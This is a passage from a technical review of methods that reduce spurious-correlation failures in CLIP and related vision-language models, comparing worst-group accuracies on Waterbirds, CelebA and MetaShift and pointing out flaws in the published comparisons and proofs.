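The CelebA results also suggest that CLIP's image embeddings may not need to change. DPT trains only a text prompt and reaches 88.4% with ViT-L/14, about the same as You and colleagues got by training the end of an image encoder with human group labels. Even the ResNet-50 embeddings seem to contain enough information for Waterbirds, since a prompt trained with Group DRO matches the contrastive adapter's 83.7%.

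For CelebA, Jiang and colleagues also claim that DPT outperforms the best methods that train an entire ResNet-50. Their comparison leaves out SSA and PG-DRO, which had reached 89.8% and 90.0%, so DPT's best result of 90.0% at most ties the earlier record. On Waterbirds, DPT's 86.5% is slightly below the 87.6% that Ghosal and Li got by training a ResNet-50 with Group DRO on CLIP's labels.

### The cost in average accuracy

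DPT has an average accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds, 7.4 points lower than the 97.6% of a linear probe on the same embeddings, but its worst-group accuracy is 20.6 points higher. The two averages may not be directly comparable, because the probe's must be weighted by each group's share of the training set.

DPT's average is probably unweighted. CoOp minimises the average loss on the training images, and a classifier could score 95% on the weighted average using only the background. CoOp's reported average is only 90.8%, which suggests that Jiang and colleagues used unweighted averages for their own runs and copied the probe's figure from earlier work. If so, DPT lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points compared with CoOp. The drop would be larger on new images with the training mix, because half of the test images break the usual pairing.

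This also weakens the claim that DPT has the smallest gap. DPT's gap of 3.7 points on Waterbirds may not be comparable to the contrastive adapter's 9.3, which probably comes from a weighted average.

CelebA allows a cleaner comparison, because its test set has nearly the same mix of groups as its training set. DPT's average accuracy is 89.7%, 4.7 points below CoOp's, which means about 940 more errors among the 19,962 test portraits. DPT classifies at least 116 more blond men correctly, so it must make at least 1,050 more errors on everyone else, or about nine for each additional blond man it gets right.

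AFR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 7.3 points lower than DPT's, but its average accuracy is 94.5%, almost the same as CoOp's. The choice between AFR and DPT depends on whether a user cares more about total errors or about how unevenly errors fall across groups.

### BLIP, ALIGN and two more CLIP models

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four other models. They do not say whether BLIP and ALIGN produced their own pseudo-labels or used CLIP's. The table compares DPT's worst-group accuracy with that of Group DRO, which used human annotations.

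| Model | Waterbirds, Group DRO | Waterbirds, DPT | CelebA, Group DRO | CelebA, DPT | MetaShift, Group DRO | MetaShift, DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 80.1% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| ALIGN | 66.5% | 76.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 66.5% (probably an error) | 84.6% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 84.4% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.8% | 81.6% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 84.6% | 87.7% |

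DPT improves on CoOp for every model and dataset. The gains are 28 to 50 points on Waterbirds and 59 to 66 on CelebA, too large to be chance, but only 3 to 8 points on MetaShift. On MetaShift, tuning ALIGN with DPT lowers its accuracy from 89.2% zero-shot to 84.6%.

The Group DRO results for ALIGN on MetaShift are almost certainly a copying error, because the worst-group accuracy, average accuracy and gap (66.5%, 76.4% and 9.9 points) are identical to those for Waterbirds. DPT's apparent 18-point lead over Group DRO on MetaShift is therefore unreliable.

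Other rows repeat in the same way. For Orth-Proj, a method that corrects CLIP without training, the ResNet-50 figures for CelebA are the same as the ViT-L/14 figures for Waterbirds. Its ResNet-50 figures for MetaShift match those of DPS+RNS. With BLIP, Group DRO and DPT have the same three MetaShift figures, which could be a coincidence in such a small test set. These repetitions don't affect DPT's main results on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they make some of its comparisons with other methods unreliable.

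## 2025 to 2026: tuning when nobody has named the attribute

DPT works only if someone names the spurious attribute. Three methods from 2025 and 2026 try to remove this requirement. PPA trains a deliberately biased classifier and examines its mistakes, SAS queries a language model for attributes that might mislead, and D2CP searches for them among the variables that control an image generator.

### Removing the class from the image

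*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) starts from JTT's assumption that a first model makes many of its mistakes on minority images. These mistakes identify minority images better when the model relies more on the spurious attribute, so the method, PPA, removes class information before training the first model.

PPA stacks the text embeddings of the class names, such as "waterbird" and "landbird", as the rows of a matrix Z. It then multiplies every image embedding by

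Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along the text vectors. What remains has a similarity of exactly zero with both class texts, so the zero-shot rule can no longer tell the classes apart. A linear probe trained on the remainder has to find other cues to the label, and in Waterbirds the background is an obvious one. PPA corrects this probe for unequal class sizes, and the images it still misclassifies become the minority pseudo-group of their class.

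Zhu and colleagues support the idea with a result for linear regression. If γ is the weight of the spurious feature when all core features are available, its weight after the removal of some of them is

γ′ = γ + (r_s · r_o) / (r_s · r_s)

Here r_o is the contribution of the removed core features and r_s is the spurious feature, each without the part that the remaining core features can predict. Suppose the bird's shape fully determines the label, the background matches the label in 95% of images, and both are coded as +1 or −1. With the shape available, the background has a weight of 0. If the projection removed the shape completely, the background's weight would rise to 0.9.

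The real projection is less selective. It acts on the whole embedding, so it also removes background information if the text embedding of "waterbird" points partly towards water. It removes only two of the 1,024 directions in CLIP's ResNet-50 embedding, and the bird may still be identifiable from the rest.

Even so, the mistakes became more useful for finding the minority group. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the method of Zhu and colleagues flagged about 100 images, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4% recall, 44.3% precision). JTT found 44 of these birds in a set of about 180 images, and zero-shot errors, which contrastive adapters use, included 26 in about 170. Naming the background still gives a cleaner group, since the zero-shot labels of Ghosal and Li put 47 of the 56 birds into a group of 65.

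### Predicting groups, then adding them up

PPA's second classifier predicts the pseudo-group instead of the class. It has four outputs for Waterbirds, and during training PPA adds τ ln β_g to the score h_g of each group, where β_g is the group's share of the training images:

loss = −ln [exp(h_g + τ ln β_g) / Σₖ exp(hₖ + τ ln βₖ)]

With τ = 1 and the true group sizes, this term is −4.45 for waterbirds on land and −0.32 for landbirds on land. A waterbird on land must therefore score 4.13 higher to be judged equally likely. PPA drops the terms after training, which leaves the small group with a 4.13 advantage, equal to the log-odds penalty that ordinary training puts on it.

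To classify a new image, PPA adds the two group scores of each class. Suppose each score is the sum of evidence about the bird and evidence about the background. The totals for "waterbird" and "landbird" then both include the evidence for land and for water once each, so the background cancels out and only the bird affects the prediction. Because the scores are linear in the embedding, PPA can add each class's weight vectors once and keep an ordinary two-class classifier.

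Zhu and colleagues claim that this rule minimises the average of the group error rates. Their proof contains a mistake. The optimal rule adds P(g | x)/P(g) over the groups of each class, while PPA adds the logarithms of these ratios, and the proof treats the two as proportional. Suppose the four groups are equally common and an image has these probabilities:

- Waterbird on land: 60%
- Waterbird on water: 1%
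- Landbird on land: 20%
- Landbird on water: 19%

The optimal rule chooses "waterbird", by 61% to 39%. Adding the logarithms gives −5.1 for waterbird and −3.3 for landbird, so PPA would choose "landbird". The two rules agree when bird and background contribute independent evidence, as in the cancellation above, but this independence is an extra assumption.

### PPA's results

PPA also works with other trainable parts. For prompt tuning, each pseudo-group gets its own 16 vectors in front of the class name. The table shows worst-group accuracies in percent. The DPT results in the last row are from Jiang and colleagues, and the rest are from Zhu and colleagues.

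| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, ordinary training | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 28.3 | 84.6 |
| Linear probe, PPA | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| CoOp, ordinary training | 61.7 | 35.0 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 91.9 |
| CoOp, PPA | 83.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 93.7 |
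| DPT | 81.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 |

PPA's linear probe beats DPT in all six columns, but DPT trains a prompt. When PPA also trains a prompt, the two methods are within three points of each other in all six, and DPT is ahead on CelebA with ViT-L/14. So PPA comes close to DPT without a named attribute. However, Zhu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set. They claim only that the training set needs no group labels. Jiang and colleagues apparently used CLIP's labels for validation as well.

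Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their method beats DPS+RNS by 7 to 17 points with ResNet-50. Its lead over contrastive adapters amounts to only about four more correctly classified birds on Waterbirds and two more portraits on CelebA, if the worst groups are waterbirds on land and blond men.

On ResNet-50, removing the projection lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 70.0% on CelebA. Using true group labels with the complete method raised accuracy to only 86.8% and 91.5%, so better labels would add little. Training the full network instead of a linear layer gave 83.7% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, which is more evidence that CLIP's frozen embeddings are good enough for these two tasks.

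Zhu and colleagues also used the validation set to choose τ, but this made little difference. With τ fixed at 1, worst-group accuracy was 82.7% on Waterbirds, 91.1% on CelebA and 89.8% on MetaShift. BAR is a stricter test. It covers six actions that each have a typical location in the training set, such as a rock wall for climbing, and other locations in the test set. BAR has no validation set, so they used the last checkpoint, although they did add 5% of the test images to the training data. With ResNet-50, PPA reached 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for an ordinary probe, 58.5% for JTT and 74.4% zero-shot. With ViT-L/14, it reached 91.5%, only 1.3 points above JTT.

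PPA uses the names of the classes instead of the name of the attribute, so CLIP's text encoder has to represent those names well. Zhu and colleagues expect it to work less well for tasks such as diagnosing a specific illness from X-rays.

### Asking a language model for suspects

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, still use named spurious attributes, but they have a model name them. They noticed the need for this in methods that add visual attributes to prompts. A language model asked what a mountain bike looks like lists wheels and handlebars, but sometimes also trees and a road. Spurious attributes like these made up less than 7% of the total in two such methods. Removing them by hand raised accuracy on classes absent from training from 65.3% to 67.7% in one method and from 66.1% to 67.7% in the other, averaged over four datasets.

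Their automatic version, Spurious Attribute Probing, has two stages. In the first, GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, lists what is visible in training images of a class, identifies which of these things are part of the object, and describes the object in detail. This separates core attributes from everything else in the images.

An object in the background may be there by chance, so the second stage measures whether it affects predictions. A concept bottleneck model scores each image against the text of every attribute and predicts the class from these scores with a linear layer. The layer's weights show how much each attribute contributes to the prediction. A non-core attribute is spurious if its weight is at least as high as the lowest weight of any core attribute. For example, if the core attributes of a laptop have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a computer mouse with a weight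 of 0.6 would be spurious, but a coffee cup with a weight of 0.1 would not.

The second part, Spurious Attribute Shielding (SAS), changes the tuning. For each spurious attribute, it creates a *pseudo-category* with 16 pictures, which the image generator Stable Diffusion produces by default. The model then learns an extra task alongside the usual one:

total loss = usual loss + λ · (loss for telling each class from its pseudo-categories)

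If "mouse" is a pseudo-category for "laptop", a prompt that recognises laptops by the mouse will confuse the two and incur a loss. The method needs no group labels for the training images. A λ of about 2 worked best.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the extra pictures alone could explain the gain. They averaged accuracy on new classes over 11 datasets and three tuning methods:

| Training images per class | Accuracy on new classes |
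|---|---|
| 16 real images | 72.9% |
| 16 real images and 16 generated images of the class | 73.5% |
| 32 real images | 74.3% |
| 16 real images and pictures of spurious attributes | 76.4% |

SAS also improves accuracy more on images where shortcuts fail. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of one prompt-tuning method from 72.5% to 73.8% on the full test set, and from 63.1% to 68.6% on test images without the identified attributes.

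With CoOp as the tuning method, SAS reached worst-group accuracies of 89.7% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA. These results are harder to explain than the ones on ImageNet. On Waterbirds, a model can tell waterbirds from pictures of an empty lake by detecting any bird, which does not help it tell waterbirds from landbirds. In CelebA, gender is not a separate object in the portrait, so asking whether it is "part of" blond hair fits the dataset poorly.

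This approach can help find unsuspected shortcuts because GPT-4V may list objects that a developer would overlook. It also brings in outside knowledge, such as the fact that a road is not part of a bicycle. Lin and colleagues showed that such knowledge cannot come from images and class labels alone. The list is limited to what GPT-4V can recognize and name.

### Mining concepts from an image generator

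*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents D2CP, a method that does not name any attributes. It starts with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. An encoder turns each training image into a set of *concept tokens*, and the diffusion model learns to rebuild the image using these tokens. This encourages each token to represent a separate property. In portraits, one token might represent hairstyle and another pose.

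The method then looks for tokens that a biased classifier relies on:

1. Train a linear classifier on all the tokens in the ordinary way.
2. In each class, keep the images it classifies most confidently and average each of their tokens.
3. Score token k in class c by r = |Ē_{c,k} · ΔW_k|, where Ē_{c,k} is the average token and ΔW_k is the difference between the classifier's weights for the two classes.
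4. Keep the tokens with the highest scores in both classes, and use them to give each image one of two pseudo-labels.

A high score means that a token strongly influences the prediction, but the token may not be spurious. Hair colour defines the label in CelebA, so a token for hair colour should also score highly. Like JTT, the method must therefore assume that the biased classifier relies more on the spurious attribute. To check this on CelebA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the selected token with one from another portrait. The generated faces changed gender while most other details stayed the same.

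They also compared the pseudo-labels with CelebA's gender labels:

| Group | Correct pseudo-labels, training | Correct pseudo-labels, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Men, not blond | 79.7% | 81.2% |
| Women, blond | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Men, blond | 50.3% | 70.9% |

The labels are worst for blond men, the group that matters most, where they are no better than chance. Blond hair makes the method more likely to label a person as a woman, whatever their gender. CLIP's background labels for Waterbirds have a similar weakness. But CLIP's gender labels were at least 97.1% correct in every group of CelebA, so on this dataset naming the attribute in one word worked far better than searching for concepts.

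Even so, about 70% of the members of the blond-men pseudo-group are blond men (698, with 297 blond women). Weighting the two blond pseudo-groups equally would raise blond men's share of the blond class's weight from 6% to about 37%.

### Two branches and a second set of labels

D2CP adapts a frozen image transformer, ViT-B/16, by training two sets of vectors inside the image encoder. It trains one set to predict the class and the other to predict the spurious pseudo-label, each with its own linear classifier.

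The branches then filter each other's features. For a classifier with weights W, let B be a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of W. Multiplying a feature vector by

P(W) = I − BBᵀ

removes the directions that this classifier reads. D2CP applies the projection from the attribute classifier to the class branch, and the projection from the class classifier to the attribute branch. PPA uses the same kind of projection for the opposite purpose, since it removes the class to make a model more biased. D2CP recalculates both projections at every step and trains both branches with Group DRO on the pseudo-groups.

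D2CP adds a second Group DRO loss over groups formed with labels from XRM, a method from *Discovering environments with XRM* (2024). XRM trains two copies of a network, each on a random half of the images, and also trains each copy to reproduce the other's confident mistakes, which strengthens its bias. It then labels each image by whether the copy that did not train on it classifies it correctly.

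The ablation results show how much XRM contributes. These are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Mined labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| XRM labels | 86.3% | 84.6% | 74.9% |
| Mined and XRM labels | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Mined labels, two branches | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
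| Mined and XRM labels, two branches | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

XRM's labels alone worked about as well as the mined ones and didn't require a diffusion model. Adding the second branch to the mined labels lowered accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and it helped on all three datasets only when XRM was also used. Some of these differences may be noise, since several standard deviations are above 2 points and reach 10 on MetaShift.

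Zhao and colleagues also trained the two branches, without XRM, on three kinds of attribute labels:

| Attribute labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.3% | 68.5% |
| Mined | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| True | 90.4% | 89.8% |

Using mined labels instead of true ones lowered accuracy by about one point on CelebA, which is within the variation between runs, and by seven points on Waterbirds. The mined labels may also explain why the second branch hurt accuracy on Waterbirds. If they partly reflect the bird, projecting away the attribute also removes some information about the bird. With true labels, the same two branches did very well.

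The random labels are a useful control that the DPT experiments lacked. Accuracy with them was close to that of ordinary prompt tuning, so D2CP's improvement over prompt tuning depends on what the labels contain.

### What the published comparisons measure

Zhao and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy on all four of their datasets among methods that use no group labels. They took most of the other results from the original papers, which used different image networks. For some methods the network even changes from one column to the next:

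| Method | Waterbirds | Network | CelebA | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Contrastive adapter | 86.9% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 90.0% | CLIP ResNet-50 |
| PPA | 87.2% | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 91.1% | CLIP ResNet-50 |
| D2CP | 90.8% | ViT-B/16 | 91.8% | ViT-B/16 |

For the contrastive adapter and PPA, the comparison uses whichever network scored higher on each dataset. This gives both methods an advantage over D2CP, but it also means neither row describes a single model. Zhu and colleagues also ran PPA on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and got 84.4% on Waterbirds. That result may not be the right comparison either, because Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether their ViT-B/16 comes from CLIP. It could be an image-only transformer, since D2CP needs no text encoder and they follow the set-up of Controllable Prompt Tuning, whose main experiments used an image-only transformer.

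The claim is wrong for MetaShift. Zhao and colleagues list PPA's result as unavailable and D2CP's 82.2% as the best without group labels, but PPA had reached 90.8% with ResNet-50 and 94.8% with ViT-L/14. PPA had fewer training images, 1,820 against 2,276. The test groups are the same size in both papers, and the smallest, cats outdoors, has 65 images.

The SAS comparison has a similar problem. Tian and colleagues normally use CLIP's ViT-B/16, but their Waterbirds and CelebA figures for the linear probe and the contrastive adapter match those published for ViT-L/14. If SAS ran on the smaller model, its lead is more impressive than it looks.

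Results from different papers are hard to compare even when they use the same network. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, ordinary CoOp has a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 74.0% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments and 58.4% in Jiang and colleagues'. The same model's zero-shot results on CelebA, which involve no training, are 27.0% (Zhu and colleagues), 62.1% (Zhang and Ré) and 82.9% (Jiang and colleagues). Prompt wording probably accounts for much of this variation, since Zhu and colleagues asked CLIP to recognise "non-blond hair". These differences between baselines are far larger than the few points that separate the best methods.

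D2CP also selects the checkpoints with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Zhao and colleagues do not say where the validation group labels came from. They most likely used the true labels, because they define the groups by the actual spurious attribute and claim to need no group annotations "during training". They could have run a stricter test with the labels they had mined for the CelebA validation images. D2CP's entry under "no group labels" probably means the same as JTT's. The comparison omits DPT, which seems to meet the stricter standard.

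The validation set may also matter for other settings, such as the number of trainable vectors. On Waterbirds, D2CP reached 90.8% with 10 vectors but between 84.5% and 87.9% with 1, 5, 15 or 20. The best earlier result in the comparison is 89.9%, so D2CP's 0.9-point lead depends on choosing 10.

### Finding associations before there is a task

PPA, SAS and D2CP all need class labels, because they look for attributes that help predict a class. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations in a pretrained model without any labels, but it is for image search and doesn't tune the model.

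SPELUNKA captions a collection of images on one subject, extracts the objects and properties that the captions mention, and merges synonyms. It then ranks the images by how well they match a query and compares how often each property appears in the top results and in the whole collection. Suppose 20% of all portraits show a smile, but 32% of the top results for "person" do. The 12-point difference suggests that the model associates "person" with smiling. Parent and colleagues found a difference of about this size for the model AIMV2, and a 19-point difference for Asian women. When they repeated the analysis on a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations went in the same direction.

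Captions contain errors, but these need not hide an association. If the captioning model mentions a property in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference

The direction is therefore correct on average whenever α is larger than β, assuming the error rates are the same among the top results as elsewhere. That may not hold if the error rates depend on what else is in the picture, as they do for CLIP's background labels.

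The properties that SPELUNKA finds are words, so a developer could use them to write the descriptions that DPT needs. But these properties describe the pretrained model, and most of the failure on CelebA came from tuning. The developer would also have to check how often each property occurs with each label in the training set and decide which of these pairings are spurious.

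## 2023 to 2026: correcting CLIP without training, and whether larger models avoid the problem

On CelebA, most of the failure comes from tuning on skewed images, so one option is to skip tuning and use the zero-shot rule, which needs no training images. Its classifier consists of text embeddings that a user can edit directly, but it keeps the bias that CLIP learned in pre-training. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias by comparing the class texts with descriptions of the spurious attribute. The text for dark hair had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the male description and 0.78 with the female one. For blond hair, the figures were 0.77 and 0.85.

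### Removing the attribute from the text

Chuang and colleagues stack the embeddings of the attribute descriptions, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", as the columns of a matrix A. They then multiply each class text embedding by

P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here the projection removes the attribute, whereas PPA uses the same kind of projection to remove the class names. The image embeddings can stay as they are because P₀ is symmetric. This means (P₀w) · f = w · (P₀f), so removing a direction from the text embedding w also stops the image's component in that direction from affecting the score.

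The projection works only as well as the descriptions. If the embedding of a background description points 30° away from the direction that backgrounds actually take in the image embeddings, half the length of that direction survives. Chuang and colleagues therefore add a calibration step with pairs of texts that name the same class and differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". The two texts should have similar embeddings after the correction. The new matrix P minimises

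‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the set S of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the two embeddings of a pair, and λ sets the strength of the calibration. The solution needs no iterative training:

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse shrinks components along the directions in which the pairs differ. For example, with λ = 100 and a single pair whose difference has length 0.3, the component along that difference shrinks to a tenth of its size.

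The method needs the attribute's name but no images. These are its worst-group accuracies:

| Text embeddings | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 39.6% | 45.3% | 75.9% | 72.8% |
| Projection only | 48.1% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| Projection and calibration | 74.0% | 68.8% | 82.2% | 76.1% |

One of the two 61.4% figures is probably a copying error, because the average accuracies and gaps are also identical. That error probably explains the same repetition in Jiang and colleagues' results table. The calibrated version improved on uncorrected CLIP in all four cases, but by only 3.3 points on CelebA with ViT-L/14.

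### Choosing the prompt by class separation

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither training nor the attribute's name. The method uses 80 sentence templates like "a photo of a {label}". For each template, it computes the image's similarity to every class and subtracts the lowest similarity from the highest. It then classifies the image with the template that has the largest difference.

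The argument for this rule is weak. Ye and colleagues reason that a template affected by a spurious correlation brings the class scores close together, so a wide separation indicates a good template. But in proving their theorem, they assume that a biased template gives the correct class almost no probability, which means the scores are far apart and favor the wrong class. Suppose a waterbird on land has similarities of 0.26 with "waterbird" and 0.24 with "landbird" under one template, and 0.23 and 0.27 under another. SAGE would choose the second template and misclassify the bird.

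The experimental support is better, at least for CelebA, where templates with a larger separation tended to have a higher worst-group accuracy in all five models tested. Ye and colleagues also compared SAGE with simpler ways of using the same templates:

| Templates used | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard zero-shot | 41.0% | 27.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
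| All 80 combined | 48.4% | 33.3% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| One at random (mean of three runs) | 45.8% | 39.6% | 68.1% | 80.4% |
| SAGE | 41.3% | 47.8% | 77.5% | 83.9% |

With ViT-L/14, SAGE gained 20.2 points on Waterbirds, but a random template gained 12.0. On CelebA, SAGE gained 9.9 points and a random template gained 6.4. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, SAGE did worse than a random template, and for ALIGN it lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 47.0%.

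### Comparing an image with labelled examples

Density-aware translation, or DAT, from Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, adds reference images to the text. For each group, it selects n images whose average embedding is close to the group's mean. It then measures how well a new image z fits in among them:

D(z) = (1/k) Σ d_k(z) / d_k(o)

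The sum runs over the k reference images o nearest to z, and d_k is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. D is about 1 if the new image is as close to the references as they are to each other, and larger if it is an outlier. DAT divides the image's similarity to the group's text, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land", by D^λ. It also averages each class's corrected scores with the plain class similarity, and predicts the class with the highest score of either kind.

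Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.25 with waterbirds on land and 0.27 with landbirds on land, and D is 1.00 and 1.05 respectively. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.250 and 0.257, so DAT still predicts "landbird". With λ = 10, the setting for Waterbirds, the scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so it predicts "waterbird". A small difference in D now outweighs the difference in text similarity, and DAT behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier.

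Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call their method zero-shot because it changes no weights, but on Waterbirds it uses 56 labelled training images from each group, including every training image of a waterbird on land. Idrissi and colleagues trained on the same total, 224 images, after discarding others to balance the groups. A linear classifier trained on the same 224 embeddings would be the natural comparison, but the main results tables do not include one.

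A variant, DAT\*, uses CLIP to predict the backgrounds of the reference images, as DPT does for training images. It still needs the reference images' class labels and the attribute's name. The table gives worst-group accuracies. FMoW is a collection of satellite images covering 62 types of land use, and its spurious attribute is the region of the world.

| Model and dataset | Uncorrected | DAT, true attributes | DAT\*, guessed attributes |
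|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 31.9% | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 35.4% | 75.1% | 63.7% |
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 41.4% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 73.4% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 69.7% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 78.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| ViT-L/14, FMoW | 18.1% | 27.8% | 18.6% |

Guessing reduces the gain only slightly on CelebA, where CLIP recognises gender well, and more on Waterbirds. On FMoW it removes nearly all of the gain, probably because CLIP cannot identify the continent from a satellite image.

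Describing each background with several phrases can help in guessing which background an image has. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues averaged the phrases' embeddings, DAT\*'s worst-group accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% with ViT-B/32 and from 63.7% to 69.0% with ResNet-50, though average accuracy fell. DPT could use the same averaging to label its training images.

### Training the encoder to ignore backgrounds

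In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) do retrain the image encoder, but before the model sees the task's skewed data. Their method, Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), relies on a scene's embedding being roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. They pasted objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times and compared each scene's embedding with the sum of the separate embeddings of its object and background. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model, and 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels.

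BAP has two phases:

1. Paste a cut-out object onto K random backgrounds, run the pictures through the frozen encoder and average the embeddings. This average is the object's *anchor*. It keeps the object part, while the variance due to individual backgrounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K.
2. Paste the object onto new backgrounds and train the encoder to give each picture an embedding close to the anchor.

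A linear probe trained on BAP's embeddings reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% on Waterbirds with CLIP, compared with 61.6% on the original embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas also removed all minority images from the probe's training data, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy then fell to 24.5% with the original embeddings, but only to 91.8% with BAP's.

However, BAP was trained on images of birds on random backgrounds. The cut-out birds and the scenes come from CUB and Places, the datasets used to build Waterbirds. To measure how much these images help, Zaazou and Thomas trained another encoder on them with an ordinary classification loss. It reached 71.4% in the test without minority images, so the training images alone account for much of the gain, and the anchors add another 20 points.

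BAP also helped on real photographs. On cars and trucks from NICO++, it raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 30 points, although its pre-training included no trucks. Zero-shot classification on Waterbirds improved less, from 51.3% to 72.1% with CLIP and from 50.9% to 59.1% with SigLIP 2.

BAP needs no attribute labels, but it requires knowing that the background is the problem and being able to cut out the objects. Rough outlines are enough, and even rectangular boxes gave 82.5% in the test without minority images. Zaazou and Thomas say that BAP does not suit CelebA, because gender is not separate from the person in the picture. They also acknowledge that the encoder becomes worse at recognising backgrounds, which would make it a poor source of background pseudo-labels for DPT.

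Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, also replace the class texts without any training. They compare each test image with the average embedding of real, labelled images of each object, and report higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. But if 95% of the waterbirds in those images are on water, their average embedding also encodes the water. BAP avoids this by choosing the backgrounds at random.

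### How much the starting point depends on wording

Most of these papers report their improvement over zero-shot CLIP, but they give different baseline accuracies for it. The table lists worst-group accuracies for ViT-L/14 without correction.

| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 25.7% | 62.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Ye and colleagues | 27.6% | 74.0% |
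| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9% | 73.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3% | 72.8% |

Changing only the wording of the class texts can have effects this large. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mentioned the background in the class texts and applied no other correction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 31.9% to 10.4%.

The choice of baseline can make a method look much better. SAGE's 47.8% on Waterbirds is 20 points above Ye and colleagues' baseline but only 2.5 points above Chuang and colleagues' uncorrected CLIP. On CelebA, Jiang and colleagues got 82.9% without correction, which is higher than the 76.1% Chuang and colleagues got with calibration and within about two points of SAGE and DAT. Rubinstein and colleagues got 83.6% on Waterbirds using species names without correction, about the same as DAT got with 224 annotated images.

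Whether tuning appears to do harm depends on the baseline. CoOp lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 59 points in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but by only 0.3 points in Zhu and colleagues'. The tuned models performed about equally badly in both, but the baselines differed.

Results for the same correction also vary between papers. TIE\*, an earlier method that shifts image embeddings according to CLIP's guesses about the attribute, scores 39.1% on Waterbirds in experiments by Ye and colleagues and 61.6% in those by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. Chuang and colleagues' calibrated projection scores 68.8% in their own paper and 58.9% in a later paper. A gain is convincing only if the same team ran both methods with the same prompts and tried several reasonable wordings for the baseline.

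Choosing the prompt wording with the highest worst-group accuracy would again require group annotations. Without them, a user can't tell whether a prompt will behave like Jiang and colleagues' or like Zhu and colleagues'.

### Do larger models avoid the problem?

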